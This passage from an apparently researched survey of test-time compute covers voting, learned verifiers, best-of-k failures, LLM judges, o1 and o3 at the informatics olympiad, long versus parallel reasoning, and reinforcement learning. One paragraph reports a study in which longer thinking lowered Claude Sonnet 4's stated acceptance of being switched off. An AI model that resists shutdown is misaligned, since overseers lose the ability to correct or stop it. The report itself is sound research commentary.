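| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 64 | almost 100% | about 70% | about 17% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | about 98% | under 0.1% |

On Problem A, the right answer's expected lead after k attempts is 0.05k votes, and random variation in that lead is typically about 0.74√k. After 64 attempts, the expected lead is 3 votes and the variation is 6, so the wrong answer still often wins. After 1,000 attempts, the expected lead is 50 and the variation is 23, so the right answer usually wins. By the same calculation, voting is practically certain to fail on Problem B. Pass@64 is almost 100% on both problems, so it doesn't distinguish them.

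Voting makes a model more reliable on problems where its most common answer is right, and less reliable on the others. Once there are enough attempts to determine the most common answer on most problems, more attempts barely raise the average score.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each attempt by the probability the model assigned to it. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, about the same as the plain vote, because the length-adjusted probabilities were similar for all attempts. They did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, so choosing better requires information from another source.

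### Learned verifiers

A verifier that reads each attempt can, in principle, prefer a rare right answer to a common wrong one. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained such a verifier at OpenAI for GSM8K, which they created for the purpose. They did it in three steps:

1. Train a language model briefly on worked solutions, stopping before its attempts become too alike.
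2. Sample 100 attempts at each training problem and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train another model to read a problem and an attempt and to estimate the probability that the attempt is right.

To answer a new problem, the system samples 100 attempts and submits the one the verifier rates most likely to be correct. Using the verifier improved scores about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. But a small verifier paired with a large generator did much better than a large verifier paired with a small generator, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. The verifier's training labels also count an attempt with faulty reasoning as right if its final answer happens to match.

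o1's 93% on the AIME came from the same kind of selection, with a learned scorer ranking 1,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues got much less from it. They tested three ways of choosing among Llama 3's attempts at the GSM8K and MATH problems: majority voting, picking the attempt that a reward model scored highest, and a vote weighted by those scores. A reward model is a learned scorer, often trained on people's preferences between answers.

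All three methods leveled off somewhere between 100 and several hundred attempts. On MATH, the share of problems that the smaller Llama model solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from answering 40.50% of problems correctly to 41.41%. With 10,000 attempts, more than half the problems had a correct attempt that the system failed to submit.

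The plateau depends on the scorer and the task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports results for Weaver, which combines the scores of many imperfect verifiers. Submitting the attempt that Weaver ranked highest gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, with 4 to 64 attempts from a larger Llama model. On GPQA, the same approach reached only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from filtering attempts with a single call to a language model acting as judge.

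A verifier trained for a narrow task can do very well. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a verifier trained for *Countdown* puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles where the 32 attempts included both right and wrong ones, majority voting chose wrongly 24.7% of the time and the verifier 3.1%. But simple arithmetic can check a *Countdown* solution, so this result is weak evidence about how well trained verifiers would do on questions that are hard to check.

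### When more attempts make the choice worse

As the number of attempts grows, accuracy from voting levels off, but choosing the attempt that a verifier scores highest can eventually lower accuracy. Cobbe and colleagues found that their smaller system improved up to 400 attempts per problem and then got worse. They suggest that a larger search is more likely to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

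A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts are right, and that the scorer ranks them above almost every wrong attempt. One attempt in 1,000, however, is wrong in a way that earns a higher score than any right answer. The system succeeds if it draws at least one right attempt and none of these misleading ones:

chance of success = 0.999^k − 0.899^k

The success rate is 10% for one attempt and peaks at about 95% with 44 attempts. It then falls to 37% at 1,000 attempts and to less than 1% at 5,000. A small sample rarely includes one of the wrong answers that the scorer ranks highest, but a large enough sample almost always does. Iyengar proves the general rule that, as k grows, the success rate of best-of-k approaches the share of right answers among the attempts with the very highest scores, so how well the scorer ranks ordinary attempts eventually stops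 mattering.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out when best-of-k is a good method. They measure how far the answer it submits falls short, on average, of the answer an ideal system would give. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper bound on this shortfall is

C/k + ε√k

C measures how rarely the model produces the ideal system's answers. If the ideal system always gives one answer, and the model gives that answer with probability p, then C = 1/p. ε is the scorer's typical error, calculated as the square root of its average squared error over the model's own attempts.

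C/k shrinks with more attempts because a good answer is more likely to be among them. ε√k grows because a scorer with a small average error can still make large errors on rare answers. If answers with a combined probability of 1/k have a scoring error of e, they add e²/k to the average squared error. A scorer whose average squared error is ε² can therefore be wrong by as much as ε√k on those answers, and a search with k attempts will probably find one of them.

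The two terms balance when k is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3). Halving the scorer's error therefore increases the number of attempts worth making by a factor of only about 1.6. Even at the best k, the shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method reduces it to a constant multiple of ε. When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large.

Best-of-k does match the best possible method under a stricter condition, if k is well chosen. For every answer the ideal system might give, the model's probability of giving it must not be too far below the ideal system's. In practice, nobody knows C or ε for a new question, so it is hard to predict when extra attempts will start to do harm.

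Huang and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule, InferenceTimePessimism. It sets a threshold from the scores in the sample, then picks at random among the attempts above it, favoring higher scores. The rule limits how much a high score can raise an answer's chance of selection, so a rare answer with an inflated score is still fairly unlikely to be chosen. They prove that the rule's guarantee does not weaken as k grows. In their GSM8K experiments, best-of-k improved and then declined, while InferenceTimePessimism held steady. Users must still choose how cautious to make the rule, and the best choice also depends on C and ε.

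### Checkers that pass wrong answers

Many checkers, such as software tests, only pass or fail an attempt. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, and a checker passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the model produces about 100 right answers, which all pass, and about 9,900 wrong ones, of which about 495 pass. Only about 17% of the 595 accepted answers are right.

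More attempts can't improve that percentage, because they add right and wrong answers to the accepted pile in the same proportion. Iyengar gives the exact formula for a system that submits a random accepted answer and fails if there is none. If a is the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted at all, then

chance of success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

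The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it does not depend on k. In the example, a is 0.01 and s is 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 0.0595. The second factor, the chance that the checker accepts at least one of k attempts, rises towards 1 as k grows.

| Attempts | At least one is right | Submitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 16.8% |
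| 1,000 | 100.0% | 16.8% |

Accepted answers are least likely to be right on the hard problems for which people most want to use many attempts. With the same checker, an accepted answer is right 95% of the time if the model solves the problem on half its attempts, but only 2% of the time if the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. To reach 90% on a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts, the checker could pass only about one wrong answer in 900. Formal proof checkers pass essentially no wrong proofs, which makes mathematics in Lean an unusually good case for repeated sampling.

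Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit for software tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used two sets of short Python problems, including the 164 written for Codex. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct.

Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. For several of these models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so they could not match GPT-4o however many attempts they had. In one typical failure, a function meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

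Stroebl and colleagues then gave each outcome a value: 1 for submitting a correct program, 0 for submitting nothing, and a penalty for submitting a faulty one. They treated computation as free. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. If the penalty is high enough, the best number is zero.

Extra tries are harmful here because the model solves the easy problems in its first few attempts, and a program that finally passes on a harder problem is more likely to be faulty. This effect was strong for Llama 3.1 70B and much weaker for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

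Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite result on the same Codex problems. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication but measures the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. GPT-4o's wrong programs pass more often, probably because they are closer to being right, but there are far fewer of them.

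Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%. At Iyengar's rates, 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's. Someone deciding whether to trust a Vicuna program that has passed needs the 12% figure.

A benchmark that uses the same tests to choose an attempt and to grade it counts every false positive as a success, which can hide the whole problem. Stroebl and colleagues tested older models on short exercises with human-written tests, so the optimal numbers of attempts they found may not apply to current systems. The formula applies to any checker that passes some wrong answers, although a better checker or a better model raises the limit.

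### Asking a language model to judge

Most questions have no proof checker or software tests, so developers often ask a language model to judge the attempts. Asking it more than once can reduce its mistakes if the checks don't all make the same ones. If two checks made independent mistakes in the 5% example above, requiring both to pass would cut false positives to 0.25% and raise the share of right answers among those accepted from 17% to 80%. If the same wrong answers passed both checks, that share would stay at 17%.

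Real judges often make the same mistakes as each other. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on attempts by Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

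On GPQA, the extra verdicts reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 points to the score with 64 attempts per question. With many attempts, more judging helps only if it raises the ratio of accepted right answers to accepted wrong ones. A developer can measure this on a small set of problems with known answers before paying for the extra calls.

A filter can also lower the score when there are few attempts to choose from. In Iyengar's data, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of software issues with one unfiltered attempt and 25.1% when a judge could reject that attempt. The judge rejected some correct fixes, and the agent had no other attempt to submit.

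Models are especially poor judges of their own work. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took four attempts per problem from small open models and asked a judge to choose whenever the answers differed. The judge was either the model that wrote the attempts or gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI, and both received the same attempts and instructions. The hardest of the three problem sets, JEEBench, contains questions from India's engineering entrance exam.

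| Change from majority vote, in points | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges its own attempts | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, with a fixed checklist | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning freely | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |
| Perfect choice among the four | +6.1 | +12.4 | +17.9 |

Agrawal and colleagues designed a checklist that made the judge check each solution against the wording of the problem. They report that it did worse than letting the same judge reason freely. The drop on JEEBench when models judged themselves is small enough to be chance, but the drops on the other two sets are not.

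The paper explains the losses by comparing the judge's evidence with the evidence already in the vote. On a development set of GSM8K problems, answers with one vote out of four were right 9.7% of the time, and answers with three votes were right 77.8% of the time. Those are odds of about 0.11 and 3.5, so the three-vote answer starts with odds about 32 times higher. To justify overturning it, the judge must be more than about 32 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one.

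When the small models judged themselves on GSM8K, they approved right answers only 1.6 times as often as wrong ones, which is too little to overturn any vote except a tie. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio was 47.5. Its ratio on MATH-500 was lower, at 11.8, but most of the votes it overturned there were close, and close votes take less evidence to overturn. In one problem, a girl earned $4 for each time she mowed the lawn after the first four times. A small model quoted that condition correctly but then approved a solution that paid her for every time.

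If a stronger judge such as gpt-oss-120b can solve the problem itself, it may just pick the attempt that matches its own answer. The score then reflects the judge's ability more than that of the model being tested. Agrawal and colleagues did not test how well gpt-oss-120b would solve the problems alone. Half of their problems were altered versions of existing ones, and gpt-oss-120b had helped choose which of those to include, although the gains also appeared on the unaltered half.

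*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tries to separate the two explanations using questions about videos. Among five verifiers choosing from the same candidate answers, the weakest gained the most from seeing the candidates. Weak verifiers also tended to choose an answer based on its position in the list rather than the video's content. But some of the benefit was real selection. On one set of questions, a verifier based on a different model beat majority voting by 7.94 points under the stricter accounting.

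### o1 and o3 at the informatics olympiad

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a report by OpenAI, shows how much can depend on selection. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a specially trained version of o1 scored 213 points with 50 chosen submissions per problem. It would have scored 156 with 50 random submissions per problem, and it scored 362 when allowed 10,000 per problem with no selection. Each olympiad problem consists of subtasks that earn points separately, and a contestant keeps the best score from any submission on each subtask. The system wrote 10,000 programs for every subtask, then chose which ones to submit.

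The model first wrote programs to generate 256 random test inputs and others to check that the inputs were allowed. The system ran the candidate programs on these inputs and grouped those with identical outputs. It ranked the groups using a learned scorer, the public tests and any errors on the generated inputs, and lowered a group's score each time it submitted one of that group's programs. OpenAI had tuned these penalties on problems from earlier olympiads. The system then submitted programs for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest, and stopped working on a subtask once the official grader gave it full marks.

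Submitting 10,000 programs per problem scored 206 points more than submitting 50 at random. Using OpenAI's rules to choose the 50 gained 57 of those points. The model had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the system could not select enough of them.

A freely available model later reached gold level with similar rules. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 problems. Their system also generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from them in turn.

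When OpenAI ran o3 on the 2024 problems after the event, it instead drew 1,024 attempts at each whole problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. The model scored 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360. The o1 system had scored 213 with the same 50-submission limit. OpenAI says the olympiad took place after the cut-off for o3's training data and that a search found none of the problems in that data.

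The o3 result still depended on many attempts and a very simple rule for choosing among them. The grader also still counted the best submission on each subtask. Without a score for 50 random o3 attempts, we can't tell how much the rule contributed. OpenAI credits most of the improvement to what o3 had learned to do within a single attempt. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second, slow but simple program, ran both programs on small inputs and compared the results before answering.

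## What can one long attempt do that many short ones cannot?

When o3 compared two of its own programs at the informatics olympiad, it could find a mistake, fix it and keep the rest of its work. A fresh attempt starts without that work and has to get everything right again. On a task with many steps, fixing mistakes therefore takes far less compute than starting over.

### Redoing a step or starting over

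Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. An attempt without corrections succeeds only if all 20 steps are right, which happens with probability 0.8^20, or 1.2%. A model that keeps starting over needs about 87 attempts on average, or roughly 1,700 steps. A model that notices each failed step and redoes it needs an average of 1.25 tries per step, so it finishes in about 25 steps.

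With 50 steps, the model that starts over needs about 70,000 attempts, or 3.5 million steps, while the model that redoes failed steps needs about 63 steps. For a task of n steps, each done right with probability p, the average costs are

starting over: n / p^n steps

redoing failed steps: n / p steps

The number of steps needed grows exponentially with the length of the task if the model starts over, but only in proportion to the length if it redoes just the failed steps. Most of the reduction comes from keeping finished work. A model that noticed every mistake immediately but went back to step one would still need about 430 steps for the 20-step task and 350,000 for the 50-step task.

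The calculation assumes that the model can notice its errors. If it notices only a fraction d of them, it leaves each step with a right result with probability

p / (1 − (1 − p) × d)

When d is 90%, this comes to 97.6% per step, which gives a 61% chance of finishing the 20-step task correctly and a 29% chance for the 50-step task. When d is 50%, the chance on the 20-step task is only 9%. Redoing a step helps only if the failure was an accident. A model that lacks a fact it needs will fail at the same step every time.

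### A separate ability with its own curve

The next table gives both models the same budget on the 20-step task. It also gives the model that starts over an oracle verifier.

| Steps allowed | Starting over | Redoing failed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 25 | 1.2% | 61.7% |
| 30 | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 100 | 5.6% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 44.0% | almost 100% |

The two models would score the same on a test that stopped at 20 steps. They are equally good at a single step, but only one can use a larger budget to finish the task. Real models also differ in this way. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that newer models benefit disproportionately from additional compute.

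This is one reason researchers treat the ability to use long thinking as distinct from the base model's ability. Developers also teach it in a separate stage of training, and it has its own scaling curve, which OpenAI plotted in the o1 announcement.

The two abilities still depend on each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that models trained with more compute score higher at any given amount of test-time compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much test-time compute to reach the same score. For models from every release period, performance levels off past a certain number of tokens, though that number has grown over time.

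### Why writing adds serial computation

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes many tokens at once but needs the results of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can perform before it produces its next token. That token then enters the bottom of the stack, and the next pass can continue from an intermediate result. A chain of thought therefore lets a model carry out a calculation with many more sequential steps than its layers allow in a single pass.

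In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of replacing one long chain of thought with many short ones. In their maze-like test problem, the model receives a scrambled list of connections between numbered points, a starting point and two possible destinations. Exactly one destination can be reached from the start, and the model must say which.

Their most general theorem compares a single chain, whose length can grow as a power of the number of points, with a majority vote over many chains of fixed length. The single chain can solve every such problem because it is long enough to carry out an ordinary search. The vote does essentially no better than a coin toss, even if the number of chains also grows as a power of the number of points. This is because a transformer with a short chain behaves like a circuit of fixed depth, and counting votes adds only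 a little more depth, so the whole vote is still a shallow circuit. The result rests on an unproved assumption in complexity theory that circuits of this kind can't solve every problem that a computer with very little memory can.

To study chains of intermediate length, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which each reasoning step looks up the neighbours of one point. If the maze consists of two separate paths, each L connections long, L − 1 lookups are enough to find the answer with certainty. With (L − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, the chance of being right is exactly 50%, and voting over many such attempts does not improve it. Coverage would be useless as a measure here, because two different guesses always include the right answer.

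A second maze shows that a chain can be too short even when it is longer than the shortest route. This maze has d sections in a row, each offering a short passage of length l and a long one of length 2l, with nothing to show which is which. The shortest route has length ld, but a solver that picks passages at random travels about 1.5ld. To finish in noticeably fewer lookups, it has to guess right at unusually many junctions. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that if a chain gets at most (1 − δ) × 1.5ld lookups, for some δ between 0 and 1, then

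chance of a right answer ≤ 1/2 + exp(−0.75 × δ² × d)

The advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as sections are added, so a majority vote needs exponentially many chains to detect it. A single chain with slightly more than 2ld lookups almost always succeeds.

Mirtaheri and colleagues then trained small four-layer transformers on mazes of this type, with dead ends added. Some models trained on examples of the shortest route, and others on examples of a full search that included wrong turns. On mazes with five sections, the models trained on full searches found a valid route every time, while those trained on shortest routes succeeded 0.0% of the time. A random explorer takes the shortest route with probability 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)), which is one in 48 for three sections and one in 768 for five. The shortest-route models did about as well as a random explorer, and with repeated sampling their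 scores followed pass@k for that probability. A program checked every route, so their low scores did not come from difficulty choosing among the attempts.

Larger reasoning models behaved similarly. Qwen3-32B and two other open models needed roughly a thousand tokens before they did better than guessing, partly because they began by describing their approach. Below that length, extra votes barely helped.

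These results show that long chains work much better than short ones on some problems, but the mazes were chosen to show this. The lookup model also simplifies how transformers reason, and no direct proof supports it. Mirtaheri and colleagues expect the best mix of long chains and parallel attempts to depend on the problem, and they suggest that parallel attempts become the better use of compute once each chain is long enough.

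### Revising answers and forcing longer thought

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) published an early comparison on ordinary mathematics problems, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, a month before o1 came out. They used PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, and 500 problems from the MATH collection. Prompting alone mostly fails to get models to correct their mistakes, so they trained the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. At test time, the model wrote up to 64 answers in a row, with the latest four in its context.

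Average accuracy rose gradually over the chain of revisions, even beyond the four seen in training. For the same number of answers, revising in sequence narrowly beat sampling independently. The margin was probably narrow because the model was poor at recognizing correct answers. It changed about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones. The system therefore had to choose an answer from the whole chain, by voting or with a learned verifier, instead of submitting the last one.

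The best mix of revisions and fresh attempts depended on difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels according to how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On easy problems, using only revisions worked best. On harder ones, combining revisions with fresh attempts did better, perhaps because a model that has chosen a bad approach gains little from revising it. Choosing the mix by difficulty could beat best-of-k with a quarter of the answers, 64 instead of 256. That comparison excludes the attempts used to estimate difficulty, which far outnumbered the attempts saved.

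They also tried catching errors with a separate verifier that scored each step of a solution. The system kept the most promising partial solutions and continued only from those. This clearly beat best-of-k at small budgets, but the advantage shrank and often reversed at larger ones. On easy problems, more searching lowered accuracy, apparently because the search found steps that the verifier wrongly scored highly. Keeping partial solutions therefore helps only if the verifier can tell which ones are good.

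On the hardest fifth of the problems, no method made much progress. Snell and colleagues also compared giving a smaller model extra test-time compute with using a model about 14 times larger, at equal total computation. The smaller model could do better on easy and intermediate problems, but the larger model did better on the hardest ones.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested longer thinking more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions with chains of thought written by a Google model. They then shortened its thinking by inserting the marker that ends the thinking stage, or lengthened it by replacing that marker with "Wait" whenever the model produced it. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the added "Wait", it reread the question and counted three.

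Forcing the model to continue raised its score on the 30 AIME 2024 problems from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems to 17. An increase of two problems is weak evidence of a general gain. Suppressing the end-of-thinking marker twice and adding "Wait" each time raised the score by one problem. Suppressing it twice without adding a word left the AIME score unchanged and lowered the scores on MATH-500 and GPQA. The gains flattened by the sixth suppression, and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

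Muennighoff and colleagues report that majority voting over 64 attempts by the original Qwen model did not match the performance of their s1 model. They take this as evidence that serial compute works better than parallel compute. But only s1 had received extra training, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of that training from the benefit of longer chains of thought.

Other experiments match the token budgets more carefully. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests how well models carry out long, multi-turn tasks. At each turn, Google's Gemma 3 either wrote a chain of thought or took a majority vote over short answers that used about as many tokens in total. Thinking helped substantially and voting only marginally. *L1* (2025), which trains models to think for a requested length, also finds parallel attempts almost always worse than longer thinking for the same number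 of tokens, though voting could still add more than ten percentage points in some cases.

### How success and token use change with problem size

The step calculation predicts that, without correction, the chance of success falls exponentially as a task grows. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured that fall in models that do think at length. They tested five models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which DeepSeek made by training smaller networks to imitate R1.

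The models received four simple tasks: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string has an even or odd number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Problem size n ranged from 2 to 500, with 100 random problems per size. Any attempt that had not finished thinking after 75,000 tokens counted as wrong. Laber and colleagues fitted the results with

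p(n) = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

The start is the success rate at size zero, and the floor is the rate at very large sizes, which can be near 50% on yes-or-no tasks. The scale ν shows how large a problem can get before success falls sharply. For addition, ν rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6, so capability grew more slowly than model size.

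A constant rate of uncorrected errors would produce an exponential decline. If that explains the decline here, the smallest model makes one uncorrected error for about every 26 numbers it adds, and the largest makes one for about every 364. Long thinking did not remove all the models' errors, even on tasks that a simple procedure solves perfectly. Some of the failures could also have happened because the models ran out of tokens.

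Token use grew much more slowly than the difficulty of succeeding by luck. The average length of correct answers followed a power law in problem size. On the position task, doubling the list made correct answers only 43% to 48% longer. For addition, the fitted scales imply that the smallest model would add 200 numbers correctly about once in 2,000 attempts and the largest more than half the time, if we ignore the floor and assume a perfect start. But larger models did not use systematically fewer tokens for a correct answer.

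Laber and colleagues varied the problems and the models but not the thinking budget, so they did not directly compare one long attempt with many short ones. The models also imitate a system from January 2025, and their range of sizes spans two families of networks, so the exact exponents may not hold for current models.

Larger tasks use more tokens, which also affects how to interpret rising costs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates models taking on larger tasks from models spending more on compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Both raise the cost of an attempt, but only the rise in relative cost means that models are relying on extra compute to succeed.

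### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Thinking longer gives a model more chances to fix an error but also to introduce one. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer thinking can lower accuracy. In one task, where the answer is always 2, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant statements about probability, and must say how many fruits there are.

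Gema and colleagues varied the length of thinking in two ways. In controlled tests, they requested different amounts of thinking. In natural tests, they set no budget, drew five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every fruit-type question right with little or no thinking, but its accuracy dropped to around 85% to 90% as it thought longer. When irrelevant computer code replaced the probability statements, its accuracy dropped to about 80% in the controlled tests. In the chains of thought, the simple answer often came up before the model returned to the distractions.

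DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the natural tests with five distracting statements, but showed no such decline in the controlled ones. The two kinds of test support different conclusions because a confused model may write more, so long answers can be wrong without their length having caused the mistake. Muennighoff and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept only the s1 answers under a length limit. Accuracy fell as the limit rose, and they suspected that short answers tended to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start.

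This ambiguity matters most for the logic puzzles, in which the model uses clues to match people to their properties. In the natural tests, longer answers were less accurate for Opus 4, o3 and R1. When the researchers requested more thinking, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered, while o3's changes were mostly within the margin of error. Gema and colleagues suggest that models are more prone to overthinking when they set their own length. The long attempts may also simply have been the ones that were hard to finish. Opus 4's decline on the counting questions in the controlled tests is better evidence that extra thinking can do harm.

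Another task asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. As Opus 4 thought longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely fixed the problem. Some of the extra thinking had therefore gone into plausible theories that the model had no data to test.

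Longer thinking can also change other behaviour. In a test that asked models whether they minded being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4's rate of acceptance fell from 60% to 47% with more thinking, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety tests showed little change.

Gema and colleagues designed their main tasks to expose such failures, and they found no similar decline on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K. Their results are therefore consistent with the general finding that longer thinking helps, but they show that a score can peak before the largest budget, so testing only at that budget may not reveal the best a model can do.

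### When parallel attempts keep up

Parallel attempts do best when a problem needs few dependent steps, when the model may have started with the wrong approach, or when extending a single chain of reasoning no longer helps. s1 reached this last limit when Muennighoff and colleagues prompted it to use up to 512 steps. Its answers to 12 of the 30 AIME problems were too long for its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and accuracy dropped sharply. A tree search over 16 parallel lines of thought, guided by a learned scorer, kept improving where the single chain did not. The token counts in that comparison exclude the scorer's computation.

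The result also depends on whether one measures tokens, computation or waiting time. In a transformer, the computation for a chain grows with the square of its length, because the model processes each new token in relation to all the earlier ones. Splitting the same number of tokens between two chains can therefore require less computation, and the two chains can run at the same time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested a later version of s1 on MATH-500 and found that a single long chain was more efficient per token, but that majority voting reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

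On such problems, a few independent tries produce enough right answers for a vote to select the right one. The saving disappears on a task like the 50-step one, where 1,000 processors running in parallel would still need, on average, about 70 rounds of complete attempts to produce one success.

### Thinking beyond the lengths seen in training

A model that learned to reason in chains of up to 100,000 tokens may or may not be able to use a million. Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, argues that people usually conflate these two cases. In one, extra compute helps only up to the largest amount the model used per task in training. In the other, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, performance keeps rising beyond that amount. The distinction applies to any learned way of using more compute, including teams of agents trained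 to work together.

Tillman defines a threshold N such that 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that use at most N operations each. The training maximum would be a poor boundary because a single unusually long task could move it. Suppose a training run has two million tasks that use 10^17 operations each and one that uses 10^21. The large task accounts for about 0.5% of the total, so N stays at 10^17. If the finished model still improves when it uses 10^18 operations on a task, that counts as extrapolation.

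Tillman describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising, so a model that improves up to 20N and no further has a ceiling of 20. The slope compares actual gains beyond N with the gains that the earlier trend would predict. If f is the curve fitted to performance below N, and C is some larger amount of compute, the slope at C is the number p for which

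performance at C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

Suppose a model scores 60% at N, and its earlier trend predicts 70% at 10N. If it actually scores 65%, it has made half the predicted gain, so the slope p is 0.5. A slope of 1 would mean that the trend continued unchanged, and a slope of 0 would mean that the extra compute produced no gain. Tillman expects the slope to decrease at compute levels far beyond N, but thinks many methods may have no absolute ceiling, or one that is thousands or even a million times N.

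Tillman says there is good evidence that o1 and R1 benefited from extra tokens only up to the maximum length used in their training. He thinks AI companies began to master extrapolation beyond that length only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. Earlier results fit the first claim. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of its training attempts, and s1's accuracy soon levelled off when it was forced to continue. However, s1 learned by imitating a small set of examples, so its limit is weak evidence about models trained by reinforcement learning.

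The claim that extrapolation is recent is harder to check, because companies don't publish how much compute they spend on each training task. MIRI found that the useful token budget has grown over time. This could be because newer models have learned to extrapolate, or because developers trained them on longer tasks, which raises N. A developer can distinguish these explanations by plotting a model's performance on both sides of N. An outsider who sees a new model make good use of ten million tokens can't tell whether it was trained at that length.

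## Did reinforcement learning add ability, or make existing ability reliable?

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to teach models to think at length, but it can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has produced one. Many researchers therefore suspect that RLVR teaches the model little that is new. According to this sharpening hypothesis, the base model already writes good solutions occasionally, and RLVR makes it write them more often. The success rate on a problem that the base model solves in 2% of its attempts might rise to 80%, while a problem it never solves would stay unsolved. If this is right, the trained model should solve more problems when each model gets one attempt, and the base model should catch up as the number of attempts grows.

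### Base models catch up at large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on pairs of models from before and after RLVR. Other groups had trained most of these models.

| Task | Starting models | Test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
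| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

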